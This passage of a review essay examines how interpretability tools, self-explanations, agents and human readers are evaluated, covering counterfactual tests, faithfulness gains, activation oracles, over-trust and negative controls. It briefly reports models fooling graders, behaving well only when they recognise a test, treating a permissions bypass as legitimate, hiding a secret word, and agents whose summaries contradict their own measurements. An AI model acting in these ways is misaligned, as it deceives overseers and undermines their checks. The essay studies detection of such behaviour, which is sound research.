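CHIVE's tool test allows reading but not interventions such as activation patching and steering, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could run the experiment itself, or something close to it. This keeps the test fair, but it removes the step that provides most of the causal evidence in a good pipeline.

All three tools read activations, so the result doesn't apply to circuit tracing, weight-level methods or training data attribution. The test also omitted input attribution. This gap matters because gradient methods were the only internal tools that reliably helped with the planted decision rules studied by Zhong and colleagues, and these methods score the parts of the prompt that CHIVE edits.

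The predictor never had more than one tool at a time. The later tests by Denamganaï and in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also gave the reader one tool's description at a time, so these studies don't show whether combining tools helps on natural outputs. It might help if, for example, a sparse autoencoder indicated which part of the prompt to examine and input attribution measured that part's effect.

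The behaviours are also a selected group, because they are frequent and their causes are parts of the prompt that someone can change cleanly. Editing the prompt can't test a cause in the training data, such as the one proposed for the Russian reply. Many of the behaviours are simple coding mistakes or odd choices in stories, whereas developers often use these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. The model may represent that kind of behaviour more distinctly.

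The hardest cases have no clean counterfactual. Suppose a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, but never mentions this. Researchers could check by rerunning the scenario without the signs of a test, but a scenario in which a model could kill someone is hard to make realistic. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, one of the researchers cites this as a case where interpretability is most likely to help. The researcher still calls CHIVE a fair test and the result a reason to trust the tools less.

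I think that reading is right. People who can rerun the model have little need for these tools, since a full CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in investigator-model fees. They need the tools when nothing else can check the answer, and failure on checkable questions gives no reason to expect better results on harder ones.

Developers also make causal claims implicitly. The blog post *Would this change your answer?* discusses a recent system card's statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, conclude that such claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence". They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone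 could have concluded from the transcript alone.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A much simpler way to explain an output is to ask the model why it produced it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such self-explanations on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of related questions. In a typical pair, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease, explains its answer, and then judges another patient who differs in one or two respects. Five other models tried to predict the second answer, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues report the *normalised simulatability gain*,

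$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

where the two accuracies are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, for a gain of 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. By topic, the gains ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test in which people as well as language models made the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

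Self-knowledge seems to account for only a small part of the gain. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For Qwen 3 models, the gain fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%, so an outside model could provide about nine tenths of the benefit by explaining why someone might give that answer. Across five model families, the models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

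Some explanations were also badly wrong. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

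*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. It also objects to tests that rely on single answers, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this matters by sampling two models repeatedly. Qwen3-32B's answers varied so much that even perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have achieved a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so random variation explains some, but not most, of the shortfall.

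On CHIVE's open-ended behaviours, self-explanations did no better than the internal tools. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of five predictors. Mayne and colleagues studied yes-or-no decisions based on short lists of facts, which are easier to explain than odd mistakes in long conversations. In one CHIVE case, a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and in its reasoning it gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

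Training can improve a model's predictions about itself, but the improvement may not come from introspection. The CHIVE researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether given edits would change its behaviour, and it became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The researchers also trained models to write full explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weaker predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which made stronger predictors less accurate.

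## How people and AI agents read the tools' results

The tools in a pipeline return heat maps, feature labels and lists of training texts. A person or language model then has to combine these into one explanation, and can get it wrong even if every tool works perfectly. AuditBench's agents, for example, missed planted behaviours despite having good evidence of them. Tests of the separate tools don't measure how often this last step goes wrong.

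### An agent that chooses its own experiments

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied an agent that combines several tools step by step. It takes a circuit that researchers have already found and works out what each component does. A second step groups components with similar functions. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers compared its answers with six published human analyses.

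| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the recipient of an object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming the colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Tracking what is in each box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

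In the first two tasks, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct continuation is "Mary".

The agent can use the logit lens, activation patching, and *attention patterns*, which show how strongly a head draws on each earlier token. A fourth tool numbers the tokens in a prompt. In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, proposes several hypotheses, and designs experiments to choose between them, often with prompts it writes itself. Its instructions require activation patching because the logit lens and attention patterns don't show cause and effect.

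For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model a fixed set of results from these tools and asked it to explain each component in a single pass. Another model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the description of the component's group.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Even so, it scored about the same as the single pass. Both did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses.

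### What a match with a published explanation shows

Equal scores might mean that choosing one's own experiments adds little, or that agreement with published work is a poor measure. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the measure.

Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. An earlier paper had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it draws on the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. In a long text that is far above chance, so the label has some basis, but it doesn't describe what the head does in the other 58%. An agent could lose marks for describing the head more accurately. The researchers also found heads in LLaMA-7B that didn't consistently behave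 as described in the published analysis of the box task.

The score also doesn't measure how a reader reached a conclusion. The agent wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to check whether one head responds only to giving. It also replaced the people with a company and a client. The single pass couldn't run such tests, and Haklay and colleagues see them as the agent's key advantage. A tested explanation deserves more confidence than a lucky guess with the same wording. But the researchers don't show that the tests made the agent's explanations more accurate, and the equal scores give some reason to doubt that they did.

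Finally, the reader may already know the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the recipient circuit in GPT-2 small without running any experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the circuit too. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because during its analysis it hadn't mentioned recognising the task, it mostly used its own terms, and it still made mistakes. One explanation from the single pass, though, contained "name mover", the original paper's term for heads that copy the recipient's name.

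An agent can guess a published explanation without remembering it. Claude didn't appear to know the published analysis of the box task, but it guessed a similar algorithm from the task alone. The same could happen when an agent explains a single output. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", a language model can write a sensible explanation about geography features without looking at any results, and it will probably resemble what a human expert would have written.

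### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether the explanations of the recipient circuit depended on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tools' results by degrees. They shuffled the values in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the reader sees the true results, and at $\alpha = 1$ it sees only shuffled ones. If Claude were reciting the published answer, its score should hardly change as $\alpha$ rises.

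Scores barely fell as $\alpha$ rose to 0.7, then dropped substantially for both the agent and the single pass. The drop shows that both used the evidence. The small change before it is harder to interpret, because a reader might recover the true pattern even from badly corrupted results.

Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the recipient's name and 5% on each of two other words. At $\alpha = 0.7$, a shuffle that moves the 90% to a wrong word leaves the name with about 31% and gives the wrong word about 65%, so the result for that prompt is misleading. But if the shuffle varies from prompt to prompt, the name averages about 50% over many prompts and each of the other words about 25%, so the name still gets the most attention.

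The test therefore rules out answering from memory alone, but not from a mixture of memory and evidence. A reader who remembers the published answer may need only weak evidence from the data to choose it, and would do worse on a circuit that nobody has described.

### Comparing components by swapping their weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly affect the model's output.

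They swap two sets of weights separately. The *KQ* weights determine which tokens a head draws on, and the *OV* weights determine what it passes on. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if the swap changes nothing.

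A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. The *silhouette score* measures this. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.33. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

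| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the measure detects shared functions. Groupings from the agent and the single pass scored in between. Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, except on Pythia-160M. Since results varied a lot between runs, someone could run an agent several times and keep the grouping with the best score.

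However, even the published groups score only 0.02 to 0.21, so either they are loose or the measure is noisy. Two heads in different layers could do the same job and still fail the swap, because each has learned to work with the activations in its own layer. Two heads that hardly affect the output would look alike whatever they do. The measure also tests only the grouping, so an agent that groups the right heads but describes their function wrongly gets the same score as one that describes it correctly, even though the description is what a person would read.

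### Misreading a measurement

Readers can also go wrong at the simpler step of reading the numbers. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents 20 tasks. In each task, the agents had to find the feature that best matched a concept, such as "Portuguese", in a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. Each agent wrote its own test texts, saw how strongly features responded to them, and submitted one feature. The researchers compared the submissions with reference features that experts had chosen.

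The agents were good at finding features that respond to the right texts. The best agent scored 92.91 and the expert features 98.92, where 100 means the feature perfectly separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The gap was much larger when the researchers added the feature to the model's activations and had a language model rate, from 0 to 4, how strongly the output expressed the concept. The expert features raised the rating by about 2.3 points more than the stronger of two controls did, and the best agent's features raised it by about 1.3 points more than that control (scores of 57.75 and 31.47 out of 100).

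Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. The agents could measure only how features responded to texts, so they chose features without trying any steering, whereas some of the expert features came from a public collection of features for steering.

The agents' mistakes in reading results are more revealing:

- Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate for "Portuguese" on a sentence about going to the bakery and on its translations. The feature's activation was 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English one. Opus 5 submitted it anyway, and steering with it produced no Portuguese.
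- GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It sensibly tested its candidate on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the activation was 70.25. Its report called this response negligible.

In both cases, a test the agent had designed refuted its hypothesis. A two-line program comparing the numbers would have caught the first error.

Opus 5 did much better with the concept "cat". Its candidate feature responded to sentences about cats (32.92), but also to "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54). Opus 5 concluded that it detects the letters "cat" and rejected it. These examples show that an agent's written summary can contradict its own data, though they don't show how often agents misread results. Anyone relying on a pipeline's summary should at least be able to see the measurements behind it.

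### Blind spots in activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model, so its training affects what it reports. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, using copies of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book".

Oracles unexpectedly read a model worse after training on that model's activations. The table covers models trained only on the hinting game and shows how often oracles named the secret word.

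| What the oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at reporting "leaf" in particular. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle still gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

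A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the secret word far more often than chance, so the information was still there, but it became less accessible towards the oracle's final layers. Undoing the oracle's training only in layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability again, which is causal evidence that the training changed how the oracle turns activations into an answer.

A likely reason is that the secret word was present in nearly all the activations the oracle trained on, whatever the question. A signal that is always there doesn't help tell one answer from another, so the oracle could learn to ignore it.

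Investigators would want an oracle to report a habit that affects everything a model does, but an oracle trained on that model might be the worst one to ask. If it doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. However, Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and five words. The effect was also smaller in models they had trained to refuse all questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

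### What comprehension scores measure

Studies of human readers often test whether people understand an explanation instead of whether the explanation is right. Eidt and Feldhus had 18 computer science students try ELIA, their application that explains several tools' results in plain language. After about an hour with its three pages, novices had answered 95% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, students with some experience of language models 98%, and the most experienced 100%.

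Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA lowers the barrier for beginners. It may, but there were only three questions per page, so an average score of 95% means each novice made about half a mistake in total. With scores this high, the questions could hardly have revealed a difference between the groups. Every student had the written explanations, so the study can't show how much they helped. In interviews, students said they often relied on the person running the session for context.

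Even a perfect score would not show that the explanation is true. Suppose a student reads that the model processes grammar in its early layers and geography in its late ones, and is then asked what the early layers do. A student who answers "grammar" has understood the explanation and earns full marks whether or not the model works that way, because the answer is graded against the explanation. A clear but false explanation would probably score higher than a true one that is hard to follow.

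Testing whether readers can judge an explanation requires giving them some that are wrong.

### Over-trust in explanations

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, ran such a test before language models became the main subject of this research. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant also got one of two popular tools that show how much each input, such as age or education, contributed to a prediction. The researchers had put faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

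On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six common problems. Two of the six were general questions, such as whether a model built on data from 1994 would still work, and most participants got those right. The average participant found one of the four faults in the data itself. Yet participants rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7.

One participant ran a separate statistical test on age, found that its result matched the tool's, and said, "All's good!" The participant treated the agreement as confirmation, but both methods had accurately described the same corrupted data. Another participant noticed the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense because the tool clearly showed it.

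A survey of 197 data scientists compared real charts with scrambled ones, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. Participants were equally confident that the real and scrambled explanations were reasonable, and equally willing to deploy the model. They were less confident in the model itself when the charts were scrambled, so the scrambling didn't go entirely unnoticed. More experienced participants were harder to mislead. But one participant who saw scrambled charts wrote that "the charts in combination help you infer reasonable things about the model", and explained why a married, college-educated person would earn more.

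That comment describes a real danger of pipelines. A reader with several charts has more material for a coherent story and can fill the gaps with general knowledge.

Later experiments found similar effects with other kinds of AI. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news articles sided with an AI's explanations and became more confident, even when the AI's label differed from the reference label. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) found that helpful explanations that support a wrong answer can lower people's performance. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people were worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions with uninformative explanations than with none. Some readers may not examine explanations closely. In the online study behind *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often spent little time on them.

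### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency, usually unintentional, to favour information that fits what one already believes. *What's the Difference?* (2026), following the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, divides it into biased search for information, biased interpretation of ambiguous evidence and biased memory. An investigator who suspects that "vodka" caused a Russian reply may inspect that token first, read a vague feature label as "Russian culture", and later remember the one feature that fitted the suspicion more readily than the ten that didn't.

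*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured how explanations change beliefs. In the first experiment, 607 people used borrowers' personality traits and other facts to decide whether to invest with them. An AI predicted whether each borrower would repay. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw how much each trait had contributed to it. All participants also made decisions without the AI, both before and after seeing its predictions.

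Participants initially gave the most weight to agreeableness, but the explanations showed that the AI gave it very little. Participants relied on it less while they could see the explanations, then went back to relying on it as before. The explanations also showed that very competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, which participants already suspected. They came to rely on competitiveness much more, and kept doing so after the explanations were removed.

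| Share of correct decisions | Before | With the AI | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made people's decisions worse. When the AI predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, participants with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without. The prediction already reflected the borrower's competitiveness, so participants who overruled it for that reason were in effect counting it twice. A reader can make the same mistake with an input attribution by treating one highlighted word as a reason to doubt an output that already reflects that word.

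In a second experiment, 153 property professionals estimated flat prices. Explanations changed their beliefs about what affects prices by an average of €299, compared with €165 for predictions alone. The researchers again found confirmation bias in these changes, so expertise didn't prevent it. *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?* (2022) reports confirmation bias from the same type of explanation in a field experiment.

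*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) combined explanations based on a message's content with explanations based on social information, and the two sometimes conflicted. A reader with a firm opinion could then have picked whichever explanation agreed with it. Unlike some other studies, this one found no strong evidence that conflicting explanations made people cling to their first decision more than other explanations did. People mostly kept their first decision whatever they saw. They rated the conflicting explanations as useful, even though those explanations didn't make their decisions more accurate.

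Most of these experiments studied people trying to make a good decision with an AI's help, which isn't quite the same as investigating the AI. An investigator may be more suspicious, but also has a hypothesis to defend. Language models can show a similar fault when they read the results. For example, ELIA's automatic checker approved claims partly because they matched general expectations about what a model's layers do.

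### Letting readers test their explanations

If readers trust explanations too easily, one remedy is to let them intervene. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman changed the predicted job to one of lower status.

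The eight participants first saw only which features had contributed to the wrong prediction, and all of them looked for plausible connections between features and predictions. They then got a slider that could switch a feature off or double its strength, and could watch the prediction change. With the slider, all eight ran at least one causal test, and six said they trusted the explanation because of how the model had responded. One participant had earlier trusted the explanation because it was consistent with the picture, and now valued being able to check it.

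Every participant corrected both faults, but in 3 of the 16 cases they did so without identifying the responsible feature. In one of these cases, the participant fixed the first fault after four attempts at moving sliders and never noticed that the text in the picture was the problem.

Seven of the eight participants mainly switched off suspicious features, while only two tried strengthening the right ones. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the display encouraged this by ranking features by their contribution to the wrong answer. One participant called a successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis". A successful correction is better evidence than a plausible label, but it isn't proof, because an intervention somewhere else might have worked equally well, as Wang and Veitch's random attention heads show. Other participants were more careful. Five mentioned limits to their causal conclusions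 without prompting, and one asked whether changing one feature might also affect others.

The shift in what people trusted may not be due to the slider alone, because everyone used it second, after getting familiar with the task. Both faults were also visible in the pictures, so participants could often guess the cause before looking at any features. One participant asked for a case that they "genuinely could not figure out" alone. Such a case would better test whether intervening helps readers abandon a wrong explanation, since the obvious explanation in these tasks was the right one.

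## How to evaluate a whole pipeline

Letting readers test an explanation helps them evaluate only that explanation. Before they see it, someone has chosen which output to explain, which tools to run and which result to show, so evaluating a whole pipeline has to start with those choices.

### Selection

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies the selection of explanations in a fairly simple setting. A counterfactual explanation tells someone which changes to their data would have reversed a model's decision. In one example, a lender rejects Alice's application and tells her that €10,000 more income and two more years of work would have got her the loan. This is true, but being a man would also have got her the loan. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, and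 by that standard the second explanation is better.

Their definition starts from the set of all explanations that the available models and methods can produce for an input $x$. Running a method with a different random seed counts as a different method. A stated preference ranks the explanations, with a fixed rule for ties, and an explanation $e$ is *cherry-picked* if

$$\text{rank}_x(e) > 1,$$

meaning that a better one was available by the provider's own standard. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it also covers an investigator who honestly finds a lower-ranked result more convincing. But it does need a ranking, and nobody can show that an investigator departed from a ranking that the investigator never stated.

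Hinns and colleagues then tried to detect cherry-picking in Adult, a standard dataset of census records. A provider generated ten explanations per person and secretly avoided choosing any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code and seeds could see that closer explanations existed when the provider claimed to pick the one closest to the person's real data. But when the provider claimed to change as few facts as possible, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first ten cases and only 8 in the first 100. Many explanations change the same number of facts, so the provider could follow its hidden preference when choosing among ties without contradicting its claim.

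Cherry-picking is harder to detect without the seeds. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, averaging each run's results over 500 people. In each pair, one run excluded the forbidden changes and the other had no restrictions. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer facts, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the honest ones.

Rerunning the provider's code shows that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but it can't rule out selection because it doesn't show how many other procedures the provider tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues call leaving them out *omittance*. They conclude that providers should commit to seeds, settings and a computing budget beforehand, because auditors can rarely detect selection afterwards.

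The study covers small classifiers and a provider who wants to deceive. Researchers who build interpretability pipelines usually don't want to deceive anyone, but they make many more choices, and an honest preference for clear results can have the same effect as an intent to deceive.

### The cost of free choice

Suppose an investigator has five options for each of three tools, such as five baselines for integrated gradients, five sparse autoencoders and five databases for retrieval. That makes $5^3 = 125$ possible pipelines. Suppose also that each has an independent 5% chance of producing a convincing but false story about a given output. The chance that at least one of them does so is

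$$1 - 0.95^{125} \approx 0.998,$$

and on average about six will. Real pipelines aren't independent, since many of the 125 share two of their three tools. If they behaved like only 20 independent pipelines, the chance would still be 64%. An investigator also doesn't have to run them all to go wrong, because it's natural to stop at the first result that makes sense.

Standardising one choice may not help much. *Explanation Multiplicity* compared thousands of analyses of a single behaviour and found that two random analyses led to different claims 73% of the time. Fixing the most influential choice, the measure of how well a circuit performs, reduced this only to 59%. Disagreement fell to 27% when the comparison covered only circuits of equal size and only the layers they pointed to. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the analyses had found something real, but two analysts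 still couldn't rely on reaching the same conclusion.

The paper proposes that anyone who relies on such an explanation should list the defensible settings, use fixed code to turn each result into a claim, and report the share of settings that support the claim. In the paper's data, 41% of settings supported the most common claim.

Running every combination is often too expensive. The alternative is *preregistration*, which means publishing the hypotheses, settings and analysis before seeing the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI experiments need preregistration because they cost so little, since researchers can keep rerunning them until something works and the final paper won't show the earlier attempts. This is its reply to the objection that anyone can simply run more experiments. Dishonest researchers can still lie, but a dated record makes lying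 riskier.

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of sparse autoencoder features, preregistered its plan and prediction before anyone inspected the measurements. The data showed the opposite of the prediction, so readers have little reason to suspect that anyone adjusted the analysis to get that result.

### How many cases a claim needs

Even with one fixed pipeline, a few successes say little. If a pipeline fails on a share $q$ of outputs, it succeeds on $n$ random ones in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. The largest failure rate that still gives such a run at least a 5% chance is

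$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ successes and no failures.

| Random cases, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

Three successes in three cases are compatible with a pipeline that is wrong more often than right. Bringing the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate down to 5% takes 59 cases with no failures, or 93 cases with one failure.

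The formula applies only to cases drawn at random from the outputs the pipeline is supposed to explain, so hand-picked cases can't bound the failure rate, however many there are. Fifty-nine random factual answers also don't bound how often the pipeline fails on refusals or long pieces of code.

### Runs with nothing to find

A high success rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A *negative control* runs the same analysis on cases where there is nothing to find, to measure how often the analysis reports a finding anyway.

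*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Trying 125 pipelines and reporting only the one that worked is the same mistake.

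*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied negative controls to the heat maps that explain image classifiers. One test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Another trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A heat map that reflects what the network learned should change in both tests.

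Plain gradients passed the test, but *guided backpropagation*, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, produced much the same picture even when all the weights were random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the heat map after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. But the positive and negative scores stopped matching the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which someone comparing the heat maps by eye could easily have missed.

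A method that fails such a test on one task may still be useful on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object and networks trained to respond to only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network.

#### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

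Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then used a language model to label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each label, they gave a language model the label and texts with some words marked, and had it predict whether those words would activate the feature.

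In many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The test did give bad scores when the trained model received random noise in place of each word's vector, with labels scoring near chance.

The labels for random networks could still be accurate, because many of the features responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". The features of trained models were less tied to single words, particularly in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, and this measure distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the labelling score had not done. Their control shows only that a high labelling score can't establish that a feature reflects something the model learned. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained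 models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the tool instead of the model. They kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest on real activations. These partly random autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), detecting given concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One version was less restricted than this suggests, since each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training.

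They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check whether autoencoders recovered them. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right features, just as it doesn't guarantee that a natural language autoencoder's description is true.

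#### Turning a control into a test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. An investigator runs the analysis on the real model and on $B$ randomised ones, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised models that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 randomised models matches the real one, $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. More models allow a smaller $p$.

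In one experiment, probes read from the activations of BERT, an early language model, whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT, although those on later layers tended to score higher. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised models. The randomised models probably did well because a random network passes on much of the information in the words themselves, and a probe can learn the task from that.

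The result of a randomised control depends on what the investigator randomises. In a test of whether the small model Pythia-160M represents where places are, researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors, which already contained much geographic information. The trained model clearly beat this stricter control in its final layers, which is evidence that those layers add something beyond the word vectors. Large models don't need retraining for such controls, because an investigator can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels.

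Controls that closely resemble the real case are harder to pass. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found that erasing a direction that encodes a cue in the prompt very slightly changes how Llama-3.2-3B explains itself. A direction computed in the same way from shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with the cue. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each group of labelled features with a random group of the same size from the same layers, which is fairer than the test of ELIA's circuits against random features.

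### A protocol for 200 outputs

A team can combine these precautions in one test. Suppose a travel company wants to know whether a pipeline can explain its chatbot's answers. The pipeline runs input attribution, a sparse autoencoder and retrieval side by side, and a language model, called the *reader*, combines the results. The example and its numbers are invented.

1. **Fix the plan.** The team writes down the question (which part of the prompt led to this answer?), the tools, every setting and seed, the reader's instructions and the main comparison, and publishes the plan with a date. Only then does it draw 200 outputs at random from the chatbot's conversations, so nobody can adjust the pipeline to suit them.
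2. **Write down the expected answer and a rival.** In one conversation, the chatbot advised a customer to travel on a Tuesday. The team expects that it did so because the customer asked for a cheap ticket. The rival explanation is that it copied the day from a sample itinerary earlier in the prompt.
3. **Run the pipeline once.** The reader may answer that it found no explanation. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) uses this precaution when it asks Claude to work out from a network's weights what the network does. Some of the networks are untrained, and "untrained" is always a permitted answer, so a confident description of an untrained network must come from Claude's expectations.
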